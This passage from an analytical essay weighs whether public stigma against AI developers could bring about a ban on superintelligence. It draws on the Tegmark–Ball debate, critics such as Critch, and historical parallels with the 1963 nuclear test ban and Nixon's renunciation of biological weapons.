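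Ball added that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so governments would have to exempt some approved group from the ban. That group would have a monopoly on a very powerful technology, which Ball considered a danger in itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, count an international monopoly among four potentially viable ways to govern AI, although they accept that it might erode national sovereignty.

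Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A ban on medicines that cause babies to be born without arms or legs would not cover a drug that damaged their kidneys. Regulators instead require the company to test for side effects and convince independent experts that the benefits outweigh the harms. Tegmark would similarly require an AI company to show that its system will not escape human control or teach terrorists to make biological weapons. He thought nobody could yet show this for superintelligence, so companies could not release it.

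Ball objected that a company cannot prove a negative. Aviation regulators check things like the chemistry of a plane's turbines rather than asking for proof that it will never crash. Nobody has a comparable checklist for an AI system that can do almost anything. Tegmark would let the law set a maximum risk and leave the method to the company. He said nuclear regulators do this when they require the calculated risk of a meltdown to be below one in 10,000 years.

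Tegmark's answer removes the need for a definition, but somebody must still decide which systems need the strictest tests, and a company must be able to estimate the chance of losing control. His answer also moves away from the prohibition in his own statement. Ball pointed out that Tegmark had spent little of the debate defending that prohibition and had argued for licensing instead.

Ball worried more about what politicians would add to a licensing law. In the Cognitive Revolution debate, he imagined the Supreme Court voting in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support such a law, but it would not alarm him, because he expected the justices to clear a useful model unanimously. But a panel of trade unions and other interest groups might block the same model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark acknowledged that people had signed his statement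 for different reasons. A retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared losing control of AI, Bannon feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. This range of motives helps spread stigma but gives a legislature little guidance on which harms to prevent.

Ball himself changed his mind about regulation without being shamed into it. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, because he did not think the next models would be dangerous enough to justify it. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that could reason step by step, and he could see how such a system might help someone make a virus. In 2025 he supported SB 53, a narrower California bill.

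### A government that wants AI for itself

A government that accepts campaigners' claims about AI's power might decide to build it. Landau-Taylor (2025) argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the United States would do this if activists persuaded Washington that AI will decide humanity's future and is too dangerous for private companies. He expects the government would fund and organise the research for military purposes. Much of the work would move to military laboratories, probably with the same researchers.

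He based this partly on the campaigners' record. By warning that superintelligence could destroy humanity, they also spread the idea that it was achievable and immensely powerful. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event run by what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by Tegmark's institute, and months later they helped found OpenAI. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement whether their campaign might speed up the research they feared, and both said that it plausibly could.

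This record is better evidence about entrepreneurs than about governments. Landau-Taylor claimed that Washington has responded to powerful new technologies in the same way for a hundred years, but he did not go through the cases. The entrepreneurs had also learned to think of AI as powerful but not as shameful. Campaigners will have trouble teaching people that AI is shameful without also teaching them that it is powerful, because anyone who says that AI could kill everyone is also saying how powerful it could be.

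Tegmark thinks governments would ban superintelligence to protect their own power. In the Cognitive Revolution debate, he said Musk had told him about warning senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would run the country instead of the Communist Party. Tegmark said China introduced its first AI regulations within about a month. The story is second-hand, and the timing may be a coincidence. His argument also requires leaders to believe they could not control superintelligence, but some may trust their own scientists to control it.

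If governments took over AI development, stigma would lose much of its force. A military laboratory needs no customers or ethical investors. It does need scientists, but the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck had little success turning his colleagues against military work. He wanted them to impose severe social penalties on anyone who cooperated with the military, and complained that they distanced themselves only "softly". Other countries would also have less leverage. Emery-Xu and colleagues observed that even a country that lags in technology can fine a company like Google a billion dollars, while states are notorious for breaking their treaties.

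### Making enemies of people whose help is needed

The 2023 statement on extinction risk was persuasive partly because leading AI scientists and company heads had signed it. A reader named Knight pointed out to Miller that the public looks to these people when deciding whether the danger is real, so campaigners may depend on good relations with them. Knight also thought the timing of the condemnation mattered. Disapproval seems to deter meat eaters in parts of India where most people are vegetarian, but if someone calls meat eaters evil in a place where most people eat meat, onlookers have to decide who the villain is, and they may choose the accuser.

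Miller replied that most people already have serious concerns about AI and only need to learn that they are in the majority. But people can worry about AI without condemning the people building it, so the polls he had in mind do not show that the public is ready for the campaign he wants.

Tegmark's division of the AI safety community into two camps caused a similar argument. Several people who replied to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* thought the question would harden opinions, because researchers who might have changed their minds would start defending their group. One cited climate change in the United States, where it became a matter of political identity and doubt grew even as the evidence mounted. Another answered that climate change is not a partisan issue in most countries, and that polarisation has had little effect on what governments have done about it. Others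 defended Tegmark, saying that people who want to stop the race and people who want to win it have incompatible goals, and that hiding the conflict helps whoever is already racing.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, another reply to Tegmark, argues that the two aims are compatible. A researcher can try to make AI safer in case the race continues and still publicly support an international agreement to stop it. According to the essay, some people at AI companies sincerely want to reduce the danger, while others mainly want status and have persuaded themselves that they must win the race. It warns that if campaigners ask both groups which side they are on, the sincere ones may side with their colleagues.

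Andrew Critch (2026), in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, argued that the harm could go beyond lost allies. People who expect their opponents to destroy them stop looking for arrangements that suit both sides and become more likely to strike first. His public example was a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent campaigner against superintelligence, told the US Secretary of War that AI executives would discard him like used toilet paper if they could. Critch doubted this, but he objected mainly that saying it makes conflict between soldiers and AI developers more likely.

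Some of his readers argued the reverse. If AI companies already treat governments as obstacles, a government that doesn't realise this is at a disadvantage, and warning it helps it defend itself. One reader compared the companies to a mad scientist experimenting on people without their consent, whom nobody would try to bargain with. The reader wanted such a person restrained and imprisoned, which is a demand for law enforcement. But someone who accepts the comparison and doesn't expect the police to act may decide to act alone. Another reader said that calling AI researchers evil already repels many of them, because they suspect that people who say this would not mind seeing them killed.

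Critch described how hostile words could lead to violence but did not measure how often they do. Critics of the AI industry can also reasonably object that condemning a company, even as a threat to everyone's life, is not the same as attacking it.

### Who leaves, and where the work goes

Shame is likely to work best on conscientious people. Micah warned Miller that stigma would leave decisions about AI to those who are comfortable working in secret. Suppose that one in ten of a laboratory's engineers regularly asks for more testing, and that these engineers resign. The laboratory would lose only a tenth of its engineers, but they would be the ones who had been slowing it down.

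Losing safety researchers matters only if they were slowing AI development. Miller doubts that they do and regards them as public relations. Companies also lose such people without pressure from campaigners. Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that Microsoft and Google had fired members of their AI ethics teams as competition intensified. The researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 may have done more to alert politicians by resigning than they would have by staying.

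Stigma could also drive AI development into secrecy. The OpenAI researcher who answered Tegmark expected a prohibition to have that effect. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* explains why secret development would be dangerous. The Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A secret AI project might likewise fail to keep out foreign spies while excluding the outside scientists who could find flaws in its safety case.

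Miller thought that terrorists and other outlaws would make little progress without large institutions behind them. That seems right for frontier AI, which needs more chips and electricity than a small group could easily hide. But a state could provide both. Another participant in Miller's discussion with Micah mentioned cybercrime, which flourishes in some countries because their governments tolerate or even support it.

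### Narrower kinds of stigma

Several people accept part of the campaigners' case but would aim the disapproval more carefully. Knight would condemn only the heads of the laboratories, who have less moral standing than their staff. The suffragette Constance Lytton had likewise blamed the leaders of the police and prison guards she met, while describing the police and guards themselves as good people. Condemning only the heads would avoid driving out careful engineers, and might be enough if a few executives could end the race. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asked why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who all say AI poses a grave risk, could not simply talk and agree to stop. If investors would replace any executive who agreed, shaming them would achieve much less.

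Another of Miller's critics supported stigma against people responsible for building AGI but not against everyone associated with it. The critic would exempt people who work on self-driving cars and people who work on AI in order to stop it. Miller largely agreed, and wished there were better words to distinguish the makers of narrow, safe systems from the people trying to build what he called a "Sand God". Without such words, the public may not make the distinction.

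Some of Critch's readers would condemn what people do without labeling the people themselves. They feared that someone called a murderer might accept the label and feel free to do worse, but thought he could stop if told only that he was doing something terrible. One of them offered to talk kindly with any AI researcher willing to listen.

Another compromise is to press for global coordination while the more responsible developers carry on. A reply to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* complained that Tegmark had overlooked this position, which holds that a relatively responsible developer who stopped alone would leave the frontier to worse ones. The position is consistent, but it is also very convenient for the leading companies, since each can consider itself responsible.

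People can also want strong disapproval without a prohibition. In another reply to Tegmark on the same page, a writer rejected Ball's suggestion that the superintelligence statement would lead to centralised development, because a norm does not need a law behind it. The writer's examples included Asilomar and the international guidelines that stop spacecraft from contaminating other planets. But these norms restrained people who had little to gain by breaking them.

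### The factual questions in dispute

People who disagree about stigma often also disagree about the danger. In the Cognitive Revolution debate, Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence above 90% unless governments impose rules like those for medicines. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover at about 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot. That gap explains much of why they value a ban differently, but whether stigma could produce a ban depends on other questions, some of which evidence could answer.

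1. How many people must disapprove before AI companies lose staff and investors whom they cannot replace? Industries that are both disreputable and expensive to run would be the best comparison, since pornography is only the first of these.
2. Has disapproval ever held out against very large profits or a rivalry between major powers, and did a substitute make it easier?
3. Can anyone measure the chance that a company will lose control of an AI system?
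4. When leaders come to see a technology as both decisive and dangerous, do they restrict it or build it themselves?
5. Does calling AI developers evil win more support than it loses? Experiments can test this on the public more easily than on the developers.
6. Are the employees who resign the ones who had been preventing reckless decisions?
7. Could a secret project obtain enough chips, electricity and skilled people to keep up with the frontier?
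8. If the heads of the leading companies agreed to stop, would their investors and governments let them?

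## Nuclear testing: public alarm and the treaty of 1963

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the open air. Both governments thought the tests gave them a military advantage, and both had faced nine years of public alarm about the testing. But they went on testing underground, where their weapons designers could still learn most of what they wanted. The case is therefore relevant to whether public disapproval can influence major powers despite their rivalry, and how much it helps if they have a substitute for what they give up.

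### Fallout and the first campaigns

On 1 March 1954 American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. It had the force of 15 million tons of TNT, when they had expected 8 million. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, includes a military study that found the explosion had contaminated about 5,000 square miles badly enough to endanger life. Radioactive debris from the explosion, known as fallout, landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to the death of one crew member.

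Japanese women started a petition that eventually gathered 32 million signatures, according to the editor's introduction to Lawrence Wittner's *The Power of Protest* (2004). Wittner is the main historian of the movement against nuclear weapons and took part in it himself. American officials noticed the change in mood almost at once. In May 1954 President Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

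The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised concerns about radioactive strontium-90. Strontium-90 behaves like calcium in the body, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and from milk into children's bones and teeth. Burr and Montford cite a tentative government estimate from 2001 that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

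Scientists gave the campaign much of its authority. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Later that year a citizens' group in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them. The survey's director, Louise Reiss, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing a steady rise among children born in the early 1950s. The survey eventually found about fifty times as much strontium-90 in the teeth of children born in 1963 as in those of children born before large-scale testing. It is one of the best-known parts of the story, but its first results came three years after the testing moratorium began, and the fifty-fold figure came after the treaty.

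The best-known American campaign group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. In its first newspaper advertisement, in November 1957, 48 prominent Americans called on all countries to suspend testing immediately (Wittner, *Looking Back*). The magazine editor Norman Cousins wrote the text. In November 1961 thousands of women in about 60 American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to protest, and their organisation took the name Women Strike for Peace.

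Many Americans already agreed with part of the message. In 1957 Gallup found that 63% would support a halt to hydrogen bomb tests if every other country, including the Soviet Union, stopped too. Because of that condition, Soviet tests could later undo much of the pressure on Washington.

### A moratorium that rested on opinion

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests. Eisenhower, exasperated, said that testing was "not evil" but that "people have been brought to believe that it is". In August he offered to stop American testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through some last tests that autumn and then stopped for almost three years, without a treaty, inspectors or penalties.

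American records show why officials agreed to a halt that many of them disliked. In April 1958 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told advisers that the country could lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies, and asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". He did not think testing was wrong. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, which Dulles wrote himself, records him saying that he would favour small underground tests if they did not damage foreign relations. The stigma still influenced him because he needed the good will of people who felt it.

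It also limited what he could propose. In January 1959 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, suggested banning only tests in the atmosphere, close to what the governments agreed to four years later. Dulles called this politically impossible, because the Soviets could break off the talks and leave the United States with all the blame. According to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Eisenhower two months later that they had "a tremendous investment" in the talks in terms of world opinion and must not let them fail.

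The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. President Kennedy ordered underground tests days later, after learning of a third Soviet explosion, and the first took place on 15 September. "What choice did we have?" he asked his ambassador to the United Nations. In October the UN General Assembly urged the Soviet Union not to explode a planned 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, but the Soviets went ahead. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

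Kennedy waited until April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests. Adrian Fisher, then a senior arms control official, later attributed the delay to public pressure, including pickets outside the White House, according to a New Politics review of Wittner's memoir. When Kennedy gave the order, he still worried that someone would photograph a mushroom cloud over Nevada, and he wanted the test there to come last, presumably because fewer people would notice it. Glenn Seaborg, McCone's successor, had urged him to approve atmospheric tests while the Soviets were still carrying out theirs, because the reaction might be "much more severe" later. The Soviet violation thus made it politically easier for the United States to test too.

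### Why underground tests stayed legal

Anyone with the right instruments can detect an atmospheric nuclear explosion from far away. Underground tests are harder to detect because a small one looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and proposed a network of 170 monitoring posts. They thought it could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. In doubtful cases, inspectors would have to visit the site.

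Within months, American experts had become much less confident that they could detect secret tests. Data from their own underground tests seemed to show that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had assumed, and a cheat could hide tests among them. The estimate was wrong, but the work was so secret that the error took years to discover. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less, an effect known as decoupling. Eisenhower heard that this might shrink the signal by a factor of 200, so a 100-kiloton bomb would look like a 0.5-kiloton one, which was practically undetectable. Latter's idea survived theoretical scrutiny, although even a 10-kiloton test would have needed a cavity of about a million cubic metres.

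The two sides then haggled over the number of inspections. By early 1963 the Americans had lowered their request from about 20 a year to eight to ten, and Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiators to accept five. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would allow two or three. He regarded the inspectors as spies, and admitted in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough, because other problems remained.

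The weapons laboratories had their own reasons to emphasise these difficulties. Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore laboratory, warned that the Soviets could hide underground tests. His laboratory also wanted to develop small battlefield weapons, and in 1958 he sought an exemption for tests too small for the monitoring system to detect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that American superiority depended on "an energetic test program in all environments". It is hard to tell how much of their concern about verification came from wanting to continue testing.

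A treaty that permitted underground tests avoided both obstacles, because it required no inspectors and let the laboratories keep working. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told Kennedy in 1962 that under such a treaty the United States could test underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The Joint Chiefs endorsed the treaty once the White House had accepted their conditions on further testing. Burr and Montford think it would have failed in the Senate without the Chiefs' support.

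### From the Cuban crisis to the treaty

In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and the crisis made both leaders more interested in an agreement. Cousins, by then co-chair of SANE, became a go-between. He met Kennedy that November and spent more than three hours with Khrushchev in December. When the talks stalled over inspections, he went back in April 1963 and spent six hours calming Khrushchev down. He then urged Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech and helped to draft it.

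Kennedy gave the speech at American University in June. Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt, and in July he accepted the limited ban that he had rejected until that spring. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate. He set up a citizens' committee, which Cousins largely ran, to campaign for the treaty. By September, a Harris poll found that about four in five Americans approved of it, and the Senate voted for it by 80 to 19. This poll is weaker evidence of the movement's influence than the 1957 poll, because by 1963 the president was also campaigning for the treaty.

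### What the test counts show

Governments have carried out just over 2,050 nuclear tests since 1945. The published counts differ slightly, so the figures below are approximate.

| Period | Above ground, under water or in space | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 to the treaty | 460 | 120 |
| After the treaty | 70, all by France or China | 1,400 |

The three countries that signed in Moscow permanently stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign, but France gave up atmospheric tests in the 1970s and China held its last one in 1980. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* credits the treaty with establishing a global norm against atmospheric testing. Fallout decreased sharply, so the treaty solved the problem that had frightened people most.

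Testing became more frequent after the treaty, rising from a worldwide average of about 32 tests a year to about 44 a year between 1963 and 1996. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to 40,000 in 1986. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty*, a total ban in 1963 could have prevented the development of warheads small enough for one missile to carry several. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thought the treaty did slow proliferation by making tests much more expensive.

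The public lost interest once testing moved underground. Wittner concedes in Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023) that pressure to end testing declined when people stopped worrying about fallout. Underground tests could still release radiation. In December 1970 an explosion in Nevada called Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet high. But the superpowers had little wish to remind the public of fallout. National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" under which Washington and Moscow would not publicly criticize each other over possible breaches of the treaty.

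### Did the movement force the treaty?

Wittner thinks public alarm did bring about the treaty. He compares a history of nuclear restraint that leaves out the disarmament movement to a history of civil rights laws that leaves out the civil rights movement. He quotes McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who said that the treaty "was achieved primarily by world opinion". In History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*, Wittner adds that Seaborg credited "persistent pressure" from movements and influential leaders, and that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave most of the credit to SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling.

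These are recollections, and officials may like to remember that they listened to the public, so records from the time are better evidence. They show that Eisenhower and Dulles worried about world opinion before the moratorium, and that Kennedy did too before he resumed atmospheric tests. They contain much less about protest in the summer of 1963, when the governments reached agreement.

Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, attribute the treaty to the superpowers' shared interests. The crises over Berlin and Cuba had shown both governments how easily they could stumble into war, and their allies were becoming harder to control. Moscow feared a West German bomb and Washington feared a Chinese one, and Wenger and Suri think the treaty was meant to prevent both. Kennedy said in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear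 weapons in the 1970s, which he considered the greatest possible danger. His officials considered joint military action with the Soviets against China's nuclear programme. Burr (2010) writes in *The Test Ban Challenge* that American officials since the Eisenhower administration had seen a complete test ban as vital for curbing proliferation.

A ban also suited the United States because it was ahead. In 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had concluded that a halt would leave the country with important technical advantages, and Robert McNamara gave Kennedy similar advice in 1962. To that extent, the campaigners were asking for something the government already had some reason to want, though Teller and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed it.

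Two specialists put similar objections to Wittner at an event summarised in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*. David Patterson, a former editor of the State Department's historical records, considered the movement only one of several important influences. Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, said that he and his colleagues responded to the movement every day, but had wide freedom to act and tried to shape public opinion themselves. Kennedy's citizens' committee is a good example of officials trying to shape opinion. Wittner ends his book on the period by calling the outcome an "ambiguous victory", as Pearson (1999) noted in *Resisting The Bomb*, which is a milder verdict than his slogans suggest.

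Neither side can easily explain the role of the Soviet Union, where people could not openly protest against the government. According to *Unarmed Forces*, a Physics Today review of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's book, he argues that international networks, including scientists, influenced Khrushchev's approach to the test ban. He is describing persuasion among experts, which is quite different from stigma.

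The treaty's terms also suggest that public alarm shaped it. If the only aim had been to stop new countries from getting the bomb, the treaty should have covered underground tests, as the British prime minister had pointed out in 1959. Some of Kennedy's advisers knew that a country could develop weapons through underground testing but thought the limited ban was worth a try. The treaty banned the tests that contaminated milk with fallout but still allowed underground tests, which few voters noticed. Public alarm probably explains why the governments were negotiating at all and why they settled for ending fallout, but fear of war and of a Chinese bomb better explains why they agreed in 1963.

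### The total ban and its uncertain hold

Protest revived in the 1980s, with large demonstrations at the Nevada test site and later a mass movement in the Soviet Union. In 1992 Congress suspended American tests for nine months and required them to end by late 1996. The Cold War had ended by 1992, so campaigners faced less resistance than in 1963.

Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later* that negotiators in Geneva failed to agree unanimously on a treaty in August 1996. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. It bans all nuclear explosions but cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. In 1999 the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. China has signed but not ratified it.

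Senators who opposed the treaty said that nobody could verify it. That argument is weaker now than it was in 1963. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an international network of about 300 sensor stations and finds no known major failures. The network has operated for decades, although the treaty it supports is not in force.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though not its signature. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, counts the withdrawal among several recent setbacks for arms control, but still argues that the way nuclear taboos became part of international institutions could help stigmatise unethical uses of AI.

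In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for such tests and already conducts many kinds without a nuclear explosion. It also found that later statements by the vice-president and the defense secretary did not clarify the order. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) cited specialists who said that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up with American knowledge.

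Trump presented testing as a response to what others were doing, which suggests that it still needs an excuse. But the experts objected because testing would lose an advantage, and a norm based on advantage lasts only as long as following it remains advantageous.

The United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing by the autumn of 2026. On 30 September NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, announced that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) linked the experiment to allegations that China is testing in secret. Latter's method of hiding a test in an underground cavity, which delegates argued about in 1959, is still the main way to cheat on a test ban.

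### The four questions

Public disapproval was evident before the moratorium in the Japanese petition, the SANE advertisement and the 63% in Gallup's poll. The documents show officials reacting to such pressure while many of them still wanted to test.

Other causes also mattered a great deal, especially in 1963. The campaign might have won only another moratorium without the Cuban crisis and the fear of new nuclear powers. But neither government probably would have given up atmospheric tests before underground ones if the public had not campaigned against testing.

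The treaty bound the leading nuclear powers from the start, which makes it an unusually good precedent for a campaign that has to restrain the United States and China. But the earlier moratorium on testing, which depended mainly on disapproval, failed as soon as one side decided that testing was worth the criticism.

The treaty moved most testing underground for three decades. When the United States later gave up underground explosions, its laboratories could still use computer simulations and smaller experiments. Nuclear testing therefore supports the claim that stigma can help produce a binding rule between rivals, but it does not show that stigma can make them give up something they cannot replace.

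## Biological weapons and human cloning

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons entirely. Campaigners often cite that decision alongside the bans on human cloning. In both cases, biologists opposed a use of their own science and governments then restricted that use, which is what Tegmark and Miller hope will happen with AI. But by 1969 American officials had concluded that biological weapons were of little use to them, and few people have ever wanted to clone a human being.

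### From the Geneva Protocol to Fort Detrick

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas and bacteria in war. It did not prohibit making or storing them, and many governments joined on condition that they could retaliate if an enemy used them first. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, spread plague and other diseases in China during the 1930s and 1940s. The United States had also signed, but the Senate did not approve the protocol until 1974.

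American work on germ weapons began during the Second World War and centred on Fort Detrick in Maryland. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) quotes the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin's summary of the experiments. Seventh-day Adventist soldiers volunteered to sit among caged animals in the Utah sun while clouds of Q fever bacteria blew over them. Testers also dropped light bulbs full of imitation germs in the New York subway and sprayed more from briefcases at an airport in Washington.

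### Meselson's campaign

The biologist Matthew Meselson learned about the programme in the early 1960s, when he spent a summer at the government's new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He described a visit to Fort Detrick in a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark*. His guide showed him a seven-storey building with fake windows and told him that it held a large fermentor for making anthrax. When Meselson asked why the country wanted anthrax, the guide replied that biological weapons were a lot cheaper than nuclear ones.

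Meselson soon decided that the best argument against biological weapons was that they were cheap. Unlike most countries, the United States could afford nuclear weapons. If Americans developed a way to kill on the same scale for much less money, they would be giving up that advantage. He thought any reasonable person could see this, so stopping the programme would not be very hard.

He also had moral reasons. He hated to see biology, his own science, "perverted" in this way. He feared that germ weapons could erase the difference between war and peace, because a country might secretly attack another's crops or health for years without anyone knowing when the war had started or ended.

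Only the president could stop the programme, and few presidents will overrule all their advisers, so Meselson set out to persuade the advisers. He knew two national security advisers through Harvard. McGeorge Bundy, who still held the post under President Johnson, had hired Meselson while a dean there, and promised to keep germ weapons out of the war plans. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's adviser, had worked in the building next to Meselson's. Meselson wrote Kissinger short papers that argued for and against every option, because he thought a president wants choices rather than instructions. He also got the names of about thirty science journalists from an editor at the *Washington Post* and contacted them all, and newspapers around the country ran articles that mostly reflected his views.

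Unlike Miller, who recommends a different approach for AI, Meselson did not try to make outcasts of the scientists at Fort Detrick. He saw no point in telling the committed ones to resign, so he studied their subject until he could beat them in public debate. Other scientists did apply moral pressure. In 1967 about 5,000 of them petitioned Johnson to review the policy and to stop using chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam. But Meselson said fifty years later that he had succeeded mainly by showing officials where American interests lay. When Tegmark asked whether anyone had told him the plan would fail, Meselson said that only the weapons' developers and "a few really eccentric intellectuals" had.

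### Dead sheep and Vietnam

Most of the public anger was about chemicals. In March 1968, an aircraft sprayed the nerve agent VX during a test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and about 6,000 sheep on nearby land died or fell sick. In Vietnam, American forces were destroying forests and crops with herbicides and using tear gas together with explosives, which made it easier to kill enemy soldiers. In July 1969, nerve agent leaked at an American base on Okinawa and injured more than twenty people.

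The Nixon administration acted partly to get ahead of its critics. Wampler reproduces an April 1969 memorandum in which the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism to grow. Kissinger agreed, and the review began in May. In October Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, passed on a scientific panel's recommendation to renounce offensive germ warfare and destroy the stocks. He urged the White House to publicise any such decision widely to counter a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

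### The reasons in the documents

The U.S. Department of State's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, a top-secret paper from October 1969, is the clearest statement of what officials thought. It describes germ weapons as cheap and highly toxic, but hard to control and unreliable. Detecting an attack and preparing a reply would take so long that retaliating with germs would probably achieve nothing. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would already have killed the people the germs were meant for. The stocks also decayed, and replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost $800,000 a year.

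The staff set out four options, ranging from a full arsenal to defensive research only. They called the political consequences of a full arsenal "unacceptable" and saw no military advantage that would outweigh them. Every agency opposed that option, except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff. As with Dulles and nuclear testing in 1958, officials treated other people's disapproval as a drawback whether or not they shared it. In 1958 they had to weigh that disapproval against weapons they wanted, but in 1969 they had almost nothing to weigh it against.

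The summary also noted that nearly any industrial country could produce germ weapons, but it did not make Meselson's argument that America should avoid showing them how. Kissinger's notes for the discussion, published as the U.S. Department of State's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, add that the country could quickly start making the weapons again if it kept its laboratories and had its production plant ready. Giving them up therefore looked like a small sacrifice that could be reversed if necessary.

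On 25 November, Nixon (1969) gave his public reasons for giving up biological weapons in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*. He warned that germ warfare could cause global epidemics and damage the health of future generations. He used his strongest moral language about chemical weapons, calling their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", even though he kept those weapons.

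Nixon also enjoyed the politics. According to Wampler, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff the next day that Johnson could never have achieved this because he had lost the confidence of the public and world leaders.

### Why Nixon gave up germs and kept gas

The U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which put Nixon's decision into effect, separated the chemical weapons programme from the biological one. The United States would keep its chemical weapons, about 30,000 tons of them, to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if they did. Officials thought gas was useful on the battlefield because an army under gas attack must fight in masks and heavy clothing, while its attacker can move freely if the army cannot reply in kind. Meselson himself thought the country needed chemical weapons until the Soviet Union gave up its own.

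American forces also continued to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with the United States opposed, that the Geneva Protocol already prohibited both in war.

Public anger probably led Nixon to order the review, but military usefulness determined which weapons he kept. People were angry about nerve agent, tear gas and herbicides, which are all chemicals, while few had seen any harm from biological weapons. If that anger had determined what Nixon gave up, he would be expected to have given up chemical weapons first.

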